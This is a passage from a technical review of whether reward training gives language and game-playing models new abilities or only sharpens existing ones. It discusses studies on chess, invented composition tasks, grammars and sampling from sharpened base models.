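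The same relationship appeared when the researchers trained a language model with about a billion parameters on mathematical text and then on reward, starting from 14 saved copies. A separate chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), reports a similar result for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Several measurements taken before reward training, including how well the model reasoned and how often it hallucinated, predicted its performance afterwards.

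These correlations are consistent with both sides of the dispute. A policy that imitates well produces more successes for reward training to select, but it also has more reliable components that training could combine into new abilities. The results are evidence against the idea that enough reward training makes the starting point unimportant, at least without the search and self-play that let AlphaGo Zero overtake a network trained on human games.

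### Correct moves raised and wrong moves strengthened

In chess, researchers can examine each decision as well as the final score, because a position has a short list of legal moves and an engine can identify the best one. Shen and colleagues had a model write 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle. After each trace, they calculated the probability of every legal move, and they averaged the results. They did this for a model with 50 million parameters before reward training and at several points up to step 750, then sorted the changes into categories. Three of them matter most:

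| Change | Correct move before | Correct move after | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification of the correct move | In the top three | In the top three, with a higher probability | Easy puzzles |
| Tail discovery | Outside the top three and below 5% | In the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Amplification of a wrong move | Outside the top three | Outside the top three, while the wrong move that was first gains probability | Hard puzzles |

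On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. As the puzzles became harder, it more often strengthened correct moves that had started with a low probability, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves.

The paper's example comes from the hardest group, and the right move is queen from b6 to e3. When the model had only imitated human games, it gave about 95% of its probability to a different move, from d6 to e5, and almost none to the right one. Learning to write traces spread the probability over many moves, but the right move's share stayed low. During reward training, that share rose until the right move became the model's first choice, though a wrong queen move, to b4, also kept a substantial share.

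Reward can strengthen wrong moves in the test puzzles even though a wrong move never earns any. The model had not practised these puzzles, so any change must have carried over from other positions through the shared parameters. If giving check solves many training puzzles, for example, the model may become more likely to give check where it is a mistake. The policy also became more decisive in general. The entropy of its choice of move, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 1.370 to 0.705. In the usual units (nats), that is like going from four equally likely moves to two.

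These wrong moves help to explain why pass@16 hardly rose. When the model's most likely move is wrong and becomes even more likely, the correct move can become too rare to appear in 16 attempts. In the average across puzzles, these losses can cancel the gains from puzzles where a rare correct move became common.

### Whether the new policy is a sharpened copy

If reward training only sharpened the old policy, the new policy might be a uniformly sharpened copy, made by raising every probability to the same power α, greater than 1, and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, if three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring and rescaling gives 78%, 20% and 2%. This shifts probability toward the most likely moves without changing the order in which the moves rank. Some researchers sample from copies like this to improve a base model without reward training.

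Shen and colleagues looked for the value of α that brought the old policy closest to the new one. This value rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, so the policy became sharper on average. But the best single value removed only 17% of the difference between the two policies at step 750. When the researchers fitted α separately for each position, the typical value was 1.72, and the middle half of the positions ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. Sharpening then removed about half of the difference in the median case.

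A second test compared the logarithms of the old and new policies' probabilities, which should fall on a straight line if the sharpening is uniform. The line accounted for 68% of the variation in the new policy's log probabilities after 50 steps and 56% after 750. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since each policy is estimated from 128 traces. At 50 steps the slope was 0.99, which means almost no sharpening, but the fit was already far from perfect. Comparing two separate estimates of the same policy would show how much of the mismatch comes from sampling.

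The conclusion that reward training does more than uniform sharpening looks sound, because sharpening can't bring a move into the top three from outside it. But this doesn't show that training created a new ability, since the optimum under a KL penalty can also reorder moves while only reweighting what the old policy could already do. Suppose two wrong moves have probabilities of 60% and 37%, and the correct move has 3%. Sharpening by squaring and renormalizing the probabilities lowers the correct move to 0.2%. With a KL coefficient β of 0.2 and a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for the others, the optimum raises it to 82%. A test for uniform sharpening would rule out sharpening here, even though training only selected among moves the old policy could already make.

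### How rare is "nearly absent"

Shen and colleagues say that reward training can surface correct moves that were nearly absent before, meaning moves with a probability below 5%. That cutoff is a weak standard for a claim about new abilities. A move with a probability of 4% has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and it would appear in more than a quarter of the groups of eight used in training. For comparison, AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a probability of 0.01%.

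A move can also count as a tail discovery without becoming common, because the definition requires only that it reach the top three. For example, three wrong moves might at first share 90% of the probability, with the correct move in fourth place at 4%. If one wrong move then rises to 95% and the correct move slips to 3%, the correct move is now second and counts as a tail discovery, even though it has become less likely. Most real cases are probably not like this, and in the example puzzle the correct move reached first place. Still, the share of tail discoveries doesn't measure how many puzzles the model learned to solve.

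On the other hand, some moves below 5% may have been much rarer than that, and a whole solution can be rare even if its moves are not. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and the model plays each one 4% of the time, it solves the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts. If training on reward then made the model solve it reliably, the result would meet the standard for creation with a budget of 10,000 attempts, even though no single move was hard to find.

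The starting policy also complicates the comparison. It had already been trained on 33,000 puzzles with answers chosen by an engine, so it no longer imitated only human players. In the example, the model trained on human games alone put nearly all its probability on one wrong move, and the puzzle training weakened this preference. The logarithm test suggests that this happened widely. The slope from the human-game stage to the puzzle stage was 0.60, meaning the policy became flatter, though the fit was poor. Some of the unlikely moves that reward later made more likely may have been present only because of the puzzle training.

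The results also do not show that the models played better than the people whose games they learned from. The models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, and a model that imitates many players can sometimes outplay all of them without any training on reward.

Public model checkpoints make a stricter test possible. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* offers 680 of them from 28 of the reward-training runs, including the 50-million-parameter run that the researchers used to classify the moves. That run's starting policy is also public, so one could sort the correct moves by their original probability and count how many rose from below one in 100, or below one in 10,000. Testing the lower threshold would require far more than 128 traces. If a move becomes likely only after a kind of trace that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 128 has an 88% chance of containing no such trace.

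### Wider search, not deeper

The traces consist of moves, so a program can rebuild the tree of moves that a model wrote down. Shen and colleagues tracked how these trees changed during reward training in models with 20 million and 50 million parameters. The trees became wider, with more alternatives at each point, but no deeper. Their moves also improved by Stockfish's ranking, more for the model's own side than for the opponent's. The traces included the correct first move more often, and the models more often chose the best of the moves they had written down.

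Long lines remained difficult. The researchers checked whether each trace contained the first one, two, three or four moves of the solution. Reward training increased the share of traces that did so at all four lengths, but the gains shrank quickly as the number of moves rose, and after 1,000 steps few of the larger model's traces contained all four moves. The researchers add that the models still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

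Part of this limit may come from imitation. The lines the models learned to write in the second stage were about five moves long on average, and reward training left that length roughly unchanged. The models also had to predict the opponent's replies. The replies in a puzzle's solution are not always the best ones, so a model may explore a sound line that differs from the puzzle's. When the researchers replaced the predicted replies in a trace with the puzzle's own and let the model continue, its pass@1 rose.

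A model's written reasoning is evidence of how it searches only if the model uses that reasoning to choose its move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that whether it does depends on what the model imitated earlier. Their strongest model had first learned to name the best move directly, but after reward training its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Models that had first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent with their moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* also reports that reward training shifted the whole distribution of move quality upwards, so better moves alone don't show that a model has learned to search. Training Shen and colleagues' models on longer sequences of moves before the reward stage would help to show whether their shallow search came from what they imitated or from the reward.

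## Synthetic tasks in which the training data is known

Shen and colleagues deleted every chess game that reached one of their puzzle positions, but they could not list all the tactics in the games that remained. Other researchers avoid this problem by inventing a task and writing a program that generates all the examples. They then know exactly which behaviours the imitation data lacked, so they can tell whether the model could have copied a behaviour it shows later.

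Researchers fully control what a model has learned only if they train it from random weights on synthetic data alone, as in two of the studies below. The other studies teach an invented task to a language model already pretrained on a large part of the internet, so they control what it has learned about the task but not its general habits. All of the studies test composition, meaning whether reward can teach a model to combine skills that it learned separately.

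### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught 25 text functions to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). If g removes the vowels from a string and f reduces each run of a repeated letter to one letter, then g(banana) is bnn and f(g(banana)) is bn. The order matters, because g(f(banana)) is bnn. A model that knows f and g separately still has to apply the inner function first and pass its result to the outer one.

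Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16. In the first stage, the model received a function's code and worked out what the function would do to various strings. The researchers kept the roughly 116,000 correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model to give the same answers from the function's name alone. This method, in which a model imitates only its own successful attempts, is called rejection fine-tuning.

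In the second stage, the code stayed hidden and the model received a reward for each correct output. One copy trained on single functions and another trained on pairs. The test pairs used different functions from the training pairs, so memorising pairs could not help.

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, but it stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. The copy that practised pairs got 64% of the new pairs right. It also improved on combinations longer than any it had practised, from about 5% to 27% with three functions and from about 1% to 15% with four.

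The model was still far from composing perfectly. If it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would have solved 81% of the pairs and 66% of the four-function problems. String length may explain part of the shortfall, since the first stage used inputs of 3 to 10 letters and some functions double a string's length.

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini to sort another model's answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before that model practised on pairs of functions, more than half of its answers ignored the composition, for example by applying one function and then stopping. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After the practice, no answer ignored the composition, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

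Training with reward clearly changed how the model handled these problems, but the behaviour it produced may not have been new to Llama. Ordinary program code often applies one function to the result of another, and Llama had probably been trained on a great deal of such code. Imitating 116,000 answers about single functions may then have trained it to stop after one, in which case reward partly restored an earlier behaviour. One could test this by giving the original Llama the code for two functions and asking for f(g(x)).

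Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the model from the first stage caught up with the rewarded model, as the base models of Yue and colleagues had done in mathematics. On problems with five functions, the rewarded model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill.

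As the number of attempts grows, the gap in success rate between a trained and an untrained model can widen for a long time before it closes. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.01% to 0.5%. The trained model leads by about half a percentage point with one attempt and by 38 points with 100. With 10,000 attempts, the untrained model succeeds 63% of the time and the trained one almost always. With 100,000, both almost always succeed.

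### Several steps merged into one

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Llama's earlier reading makes it hard to separate learning to compose from amplifying a pattern it already had. They therefore trained a small model from random weights on an invented grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. In one of their grammars, a expands into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. Reducing ndiq to a single letter takes three contractions:

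ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The model first learned to imitate random chains of expansions and contractions, with no goal and one change per step. The researchers then gave it long words and rewarded it for reducing each one to the letter they had built it from.

The model had to write out every step within a limit of 256 tokens. At the first level of difficulty, a solution made of ordinary contractions fitted the limit. At the second level it was one step too long, and each further level, up to the fifth, added one more step. To solve problems above the first level, the model had to do more in each step. It could make two separate contractions at once, which the researchers call a parallel shortcut (ndiq → qs), or replace a sequence of contractions with a single one, which they call a macro (nds → a). The imitation data contained neither kind of shortcut, because the program that wrote it could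 only make single contractions and expansions.

Before reward training, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. It solved 10 of the 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third, and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After reward training, it solved problems at all levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues graph its pass@16 without stating percentages, but they describe solutions to the hardest problems as reliably accessible.

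A high pass@16 would be weak evidence by itself, because the reward program checked only that the steps had the right form, that they joined up, and that the last letter was correct. It did not check whether each step obeyed the grammar. A model that jumped straight to a random letter would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and so a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers therefore checked every step against the grammar, and found that the rewarded model made few invalid steps and increasingly used valid shortcuts.

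The shortcuts appeared late. For the first 5,000 rounds of training, the model mostly got better at ordinary contractions. Macros then became more common and overtook ordinary contractions after about 12,500 rounds, and parallel shortcuts spread later still. By the end, the model had already used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of methods and no longer depended on finding them by chance.

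Each new shortcut was probably a small departure from what the model already did. During training, the program sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so every token of a shortcut was among the top five when the model first wrote it. The model had rarely put such tokens together into a valid shortcut that led to the right letter.

Difficulty in this test comes from the length limit, so the harder problems do not require any new rule. With more space, the model might have solved some of them by ordinary contractions. It learned a shorter procedure from reward, much as a student learns to do three lines of algebra in one. This can be very useful when a language model has limited space, but it is a narrower achievement than solving a new kind of problem.

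Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often the random chains in the imitation data contracted a word several times in a row. Models that had seen few such runs hardly ever developed shortcuts. In one comparison, two models saw about the same share of contractions, but only the one that saw them in longer runs went on to use shortcuts widely. Knowing every rule was not enough, because reward could merge a series of contractions into a shortcut only if the model already tended to produce such a series.

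To test whether a larger model would behave the same way, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. An XOR gate outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false and A XOR (B XOR B) reduces to A. An ordinary solution removes the two gates one at a time, while a macro removes both in one step. The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless symbols and taught the model by imitation to remove single gates.

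Before reward training, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used a valid macro, and none contained an invalid step. The model had also learned more than fixed strings, because it correctly used the two macros needed in training, with new variable names each time, on all 42 test circuits where they applied.

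### Learning from failed attempts

Both studies also tested whether rejection fine-tuning could produce the same skills. This method uses the same reward as reinforcement learning, but only to choose which attempts the model should copy. In the text-function experiment, Yuan and colleagues ran several rounds of it on the same kind of function pairs. The model scored only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% with three functions, compared with 64% and 27% after reinforcement learning.

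The imitating model generated plenty of attempts. If each round followed the settings of the first stage, it drew ten answers to each of 50,000 problems, or 500,000 answers, while 600 steps of reward training used about 154,000 rollouts plus those it discarded. But the imitating model generated new attempts only once per round, whereas the rewarded model was updated after every 256 rollouts. The difference could therefore come from learning from more recent attempts as well as from failures.

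The grammar experiment is a more closely matched comparison, because rejection fine-tuning and reward training used the same prompts, number of attempts, optimiser and KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then plateaued, while reward training kept improving. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with a formula for how strongly GRPO reinforces any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose a group has G attempts, of which n succeed, and the feature occurs in k₁ of the successes and k₂ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives

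√(n(G − n)) × (k₁/n − k₂/(G − n)).

The feature becomes more common if it occurs in a larger share of successes than of failures. For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step occurs in one success and both failures. The formula gives 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and copies the invalid step along with the rest of the successful attempt.

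With unlimited samples and very small updates, this difference would disappear. For a reward of 1 or 0, the gradient of average reward is

∇J = P(success) × average of ∇log π(y) over successful rollouts,

and a round of rejection fine-tuning starts by moving the policy in the same direction. The advantage of GRPO in these experiments comes from how it uses a limited number of attempts, so it doesn't show that imitation of successful attempts can never teach composition.

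Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, made a different comparison, in which the models imitated correct solutions written by a program. They trained models with 100 million parameters from random weights on arithmetic word problems that required 2 to 10 operations each. They then divided a fixed amount of compute between imitation and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both.

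On new problems of that length, the models that used most or all of the budget for imitation did best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither training stage had covered, models that used more of the budget for reward training did better. Combining the two beat reward training alone by 10.8% on these longest problems.

### When knowing the parts is not enough

Qu proposes two measurements to predict whether reward training will work. The first, full-solution support, is the model's pass@k on the whole problem at the largest feasible k. The second, primitive coverage, is its lowest success rate in the separate tests of each step described earlier. Together, they describe three situations:

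| Situation | Whole solutions | Separate steps | Expected effect of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Already appear | Reliable | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Can teach the combination if training finds some successes |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one unreliable | Little, until the model learns the missing step |

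Qu sets no fixed boundaries between the three, because a solution too rare for a short training run may be common enough for a long one.

In the experiment with strings of digits described earlier, one operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any ten. Applied in that order, they turn 82415 into 24158 and then into 54158. Of the three small models that had mastered both operations, two gained nothing from reward because training found no complete solution to reinforce. Qu also gave copies of each model 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations before reward training. The table shows their success with one attempt before and after it:

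| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0% to 0% | 6.4% to 45.2% | 75.1% to 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0% to 0% | 4.6% to 31.1% | 19.2% to 86.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0% to 47.6% | 54.8% to 97.9% | 96.0% to 98.9% |

A hundred examples were enough to produce the first successes, and training with reward then made them much more frequent. But imitation sometimes accounted for most of the final performance. After 300 examples, Gemma already solved 96% of the problems, and training with reward added less than three percentage points.

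Measuring the separate steps was less useful. Other copies learned only to move digits, then saw 300 examples of problems that combined this with addition. They still failed almost every time when asked only to add, so they seemed to lack a necessary skill. Yet they could use addition within a longer solution. They solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of the combined problems before training with reward, and between 17% and 40% afterwards. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate steps has not yet improved on predictions from full-solution support.

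A developer can also help a model find its first success by giving partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

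A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 such puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave it credit for each test case that its factory handled correctly. Its programs improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, and almost none were complete solutions. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model was good enough to find some. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

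Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, meaning sudden improvement after a long period of little progress, and say the model discovered the key strategy at that moment. But steady growth can produce a similar curve. If a success rate doubles every 40 steps, it takes 400 steps to climb from 0.001% to 1%, which looks flat on a graph, and only another 240 to pass 60%. The model may have found the strategy long before the jump and used it a little more often with each update.

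Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, the model learned to pass more test cases but never found a complete solution. VPT may have failed to smelt iron for the same reason.

Practice on related puzzles helped with HAS only when the puzzles were similar enough to it. After basic training, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns in the colours, and another practised treating the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of practice were about equally hard for language models, but only the first prepared the model for HAS, which also requires recognising a pattern.

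The arithmetic experiments show how difficult the practice problems should be. Zhang and colleagues used rewards to train separate copies of their model on problems of different lengths. On problems with up to 10 operations, like those in the imitation data, this training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped much less because the model almost never solved them.

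Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that a model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. They think much of the disagreement about reward training comes from differences in how well the imitation data covered the tasks being tested. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics, which the imitation data had probably covered well, while studies that report new abilities often use tasks with little coverage. This explanation fits most of the results here.

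### How far the combinations carry

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to combine text functions could also combine other skills. They used Countdown, a number game in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. Some models had learned by imitation to play with two numbers, but none received rewards for playing Countdown.

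In games with three numbers, the model that had only imitated two-number games succeeded 17% of the time. Adding reward training raised this to about 20% when the training used single text functions, and to 35% when it used a mixture of single functions and pairs. With four numbers, the model trained on the mixture succeeded about 6% of the time, while the others stayed near zero. It therefore seems to have learned something more general from combining text functions than how to combine those functions.

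A model that had practised combining text functions failed completely at Countdown when it had not been taught Countdown first. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs the separate skills of a task before it can combine them. But Llama could surely add and subtract before the experiment. It may have failed because its training on text functions had damaged its arithmetic or taught it to give answers in a different form. The experiment supports the view that some preparation is needed, but doesn't show which part of it mattered.

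Zhang and colleagues wrote arithmetic word problems with the same structure in different settings, such as animals in zoos and teachers in schools. If the model had seen almost no problems in one setting during imitation training, reward training did not help it there. If simple two-operation problems in that setting made up 1% of its imitation data, reward training taught it to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. That 1% may still be a lot of data, since it amounts to 100 million of the model's 10 billion training tokens.

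Results conflict on whether a model must be rewarded for combining skills to learn to do so. In the text-function experiment, training on single functions hardly improved performance on pairs. But Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with one complication at a time, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. Before training, the model solved almost no problems that combined two complications. Afterwards it solved 60% to 70% of them, although it had never practised the combinations.

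The tasks probably explain the difference. A program for even the simplest bouncing ball has to combine movement, collisions and timing, so training already included practice at combining skills. Adding gravity to a moving box may mean putting two familiar pieces of code into the same program. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the results were better than in *OMEGA*, their earlier mathematics benchmark, where combining skills often requires a new idea for solving the problem.

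Transfer stopped when the test called for a different kind of solution. The model's success stayed near zero on bouncing-ball problems in which a special starting position makes the ball's path repeat exactly. The model trained on logic circuits showed a similar limit. On seven of nine circuits, it correctly used a macro that was related to those it had learned but never needed in training. However, it never used the simplification (X AND Y) OR X = X on the 11 circuits where that rule applied. The rule is standard in logic textbooks, so the model was probably building shortcuts from the steps it had just learned rather than recalling textbook rules.

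### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Under the demonstrator standard, the answer depends on whether the model is compared with what the demonstrator did or could have done. The imitation data for the grammar contained no shortcuts, and the arithmetic data contained no problem with more than 10 operations, so the models did not copy their later behaviour from it. But the program that wrote the arithmetic problems could just as easily have written longer ones, which the researchers deliberately left out. These experiments show that a model can go beyond the demonstrations it was trained on, but not that it can find something its demonstrators could not do.

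Under the sampling standard, the same run can count as selection on some problems and as new ability on others. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for solving pairs, which it could already do given enough attempts, and it improved on combinations of four. Zhang and colleagues rewarded it for solving problems at the edge of its ability, and it improved on longer ones that it had almost never solved. In the grammar, practice on the first three levels led to success on the fourth and fifth. On the practice problems, training mostly selected solutions that the model already produced occasionally. The improvement then spread through the shared parameters to some longer problems that the original model did not solve in any feasible test.

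A 15% success rate on four functions is too low to count as creation. The HAS puzzles are the strongest case, because the model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving nearly all of them. But its original success rate could have been as high as about one in 4,300, and at that rate, 10,000 attempts at a single puzzle would include at least one success about 90% of the time. The result therefore counts as creation if the test allows 128 attempts per puzzle, but whether it would still count with 10,000 attempts is unknown.

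Most of these abilities fail the component standard because the researchers deliberately taught the parts before rewarding the whole. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept this description: "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." Composition itself may be an exception. If a model can at first use each skill only alone, and then learns a general method for passing the result of one to the next, that method could count as a new component. The transfer to Countdown supports this reading, but Llama's earlier training data probably included the method in ordinary code. The grammar model had no such earlier training, and it developed shortcuts only when its imitation data already contained long runs of contractions.

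The HAS puzzles are harder to judge by this standard. The programming language was new to the model, but the prompt explained its rules, and the test measured only complete programs. The test therefore could not show whether the model could already write each part of a solution or learned to write one of them from reward.

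## Getting the same gain without reward training

When a test can't show whether a model already had an ability, researchers can try to bring the ability out without reward. Suppose reward training raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 60%, and a different way of sampling from the imitation-trained policy also gives 60%. Then the gain didn't require reward, and the imitation-trained policy must already have had the ability unless the new sampling method supplied it.

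That exception matters because an intervention can give the model information about the task. In the extreme case, almost any model gets a perfect score when the prompt contains the answer. Lowering the temperature gives the model no information about the task, so a gain from doing so is much better evidence that the model already had the ability.

Matching one gain also doesn't show that every gain can be matched. Two agents with the same score may solve different problems, and a method that matches a short run of reward training may score lower than a longer run.

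### Chess models that outplay the players they imitated

An agent can meet the demonstrator standard without any reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess. They limited one model's training games to players rated up to 1000, another's to players up to 1300, and a third's to players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500, better than everyone they had imitated. The 1500 model did not surpass its players.

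The explanation starts from what imitation learns. If k players contribute equally to the data, the ideal imitated policy is the average of their policies:

f(move) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move).

Sampling from this average is like letting a randomly chosen player make each move, so in the simplified setting of the proof, it can't do better than the best player. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote. Suppose three players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time and make one particular mistake the other 60%. If their mistakes differ, the average gives the right move 40% and each mistake 20%. A model that always picks the most likely move then gets it right every time, although each player usually gets it wrong. If all three make the same mistake, that mistake gets 60% and the model always makes it.

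The demonstrators therefore have to make different errors from one another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found the least variety in the data that included players up to 1500. They think this is why the 1500 model didn't improve on its players. But the two successful models reached ratings of only about 1500, so perhaps a model of this size can't play much better than that when it is given only the text of the game, not the board.

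The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but it helped most in a small share of positions, where the gain could exceed five points. *Transcendence* describes the effect as removing errors and does not claim evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. If a reward-trained agent beats its demonstrators, researchers should therefore check whether the policy learned by imitation would also beat them at a low temperature.

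### Instructions for the Minecraft agent

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, taught OpenAI's VPT agent to follow instructions through further imitation, for $60 of computing. They picked random moments from about a month of recorded play as goals, and trained the agent to imitate the actions that had led to each one. If a player ended up holding dirt, for example, the preceding actions became a demonstration of how to get dirt. A separate small model learned to turn written instructions into such goals.

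The agent at first often ignored its goal and did what it would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore amplified the goal's effect on each action a:

p(a) ∝ p(a | goal) × [p(a | goal) / p(a | no goal)]^λ.

Suppose a goal raises the probability of digging from 1% to 2%, and there is only one other action. With λ at 6, which is in the range that worked best, the probability of digging becomes about 58%. Reward training can also make an uncommon behaviour the usual one, but here the agent's own predictions determine which behaviour is favoured.

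With written instructions, the agent collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the early-game policy did without instructions. These ratios exaggerate the improvement in skill, because an agent without instructions has no particular reason to collect dirt. The gain was much smaller for wood, which the early-game policy already tended to gather.

This method was less reliable on longer tasks. The agent almost always failed when the researchers asked it directly to build a tower or make planks. When they asked it first to collect dirt and then to build, it succeeded half the time, and a similar sequence for planks worked 70% of the time. The agent had the separate skills, but a person had to put them in order. It could not get diamonds or build a house, and *Interpretability in Action* describes it as limited to tasks that take several seconds. In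 training, its goals were at most ten seconds ahead. By contrast, VPT with reward training made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes.

STEVE-1 is also only a partial example of improvement without reward. About a quarter of its recorded play came from VPT agents, and the researchers compared several versions of VPT as starting points. The broad policy that had already been trained on reward worked best, especially for crafting and chopping down trees. This is evidence against the idea that reward training makes a policy a worse starting point for an agent with many abilities. Either reward training had preserved skills that the agent no longer showed, or further imitation restored them quickly.

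### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reward training only sharpens a language model, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which gives each complete answer y the probability

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where p is the base model's probability and the sum covers all possible answers. They set α to 4.

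Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can give three answers. One begins with step A and has a probability of 40%, while the other two begin with step B and have 30% each. The power distribution raises the first answer to 61% and lowers the others to 19% each. The corresponding low temperature sharpens the choice of first step, where A has 40% and B has 60%. The model then produces A only about one time in six, even though the answer beginning with A is the most likely of the three.

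Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one the base model considers more probable. It does this ten times for every block of 192 tokens, without checking whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, a multiple that grows in proportion to the answer's length.

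| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
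| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On the two Qwen models, sampling from the power distribution came within four points of GRPO in mathematics, which GRPO had trained on, and did better in programming. Lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of GRPO's gain in mathematics. The power distribution's large leads over GRPO on Phi are weaker evidence, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. With many attempts at each MATH500 problem, sampling from the power distribution matched the base model, while GRPO scored lower.

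*Power-SMC* (2026) has since reproduced the basic result with a sampler that ran 7 to 40 times as fast as the original method. The sampler matched or beat that method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

On harder problems and with stronger reward training, the method did much worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared three base models with their GRPO-trained versions on MATH-500. The power distribution recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. They also tested two Qwen models on AIME problems, where it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling.

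Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues already sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. But when the improvement in Karan and Du's experiment is measured from the low-temperature score, the power distribution still recovers 61% of the remaining gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Differences between the trained models probably explain more of the disagreement. In Karan and Du's 2025 experiment, GRPO lengthened the average answer only from 600 to 671 tokens, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues' 2026 model wrote about 6,500 tokens on AIME problems, twice as many as its base model. Favouring answers that were already likely may reproduce a small change in style but not a much longer way of working through problems.

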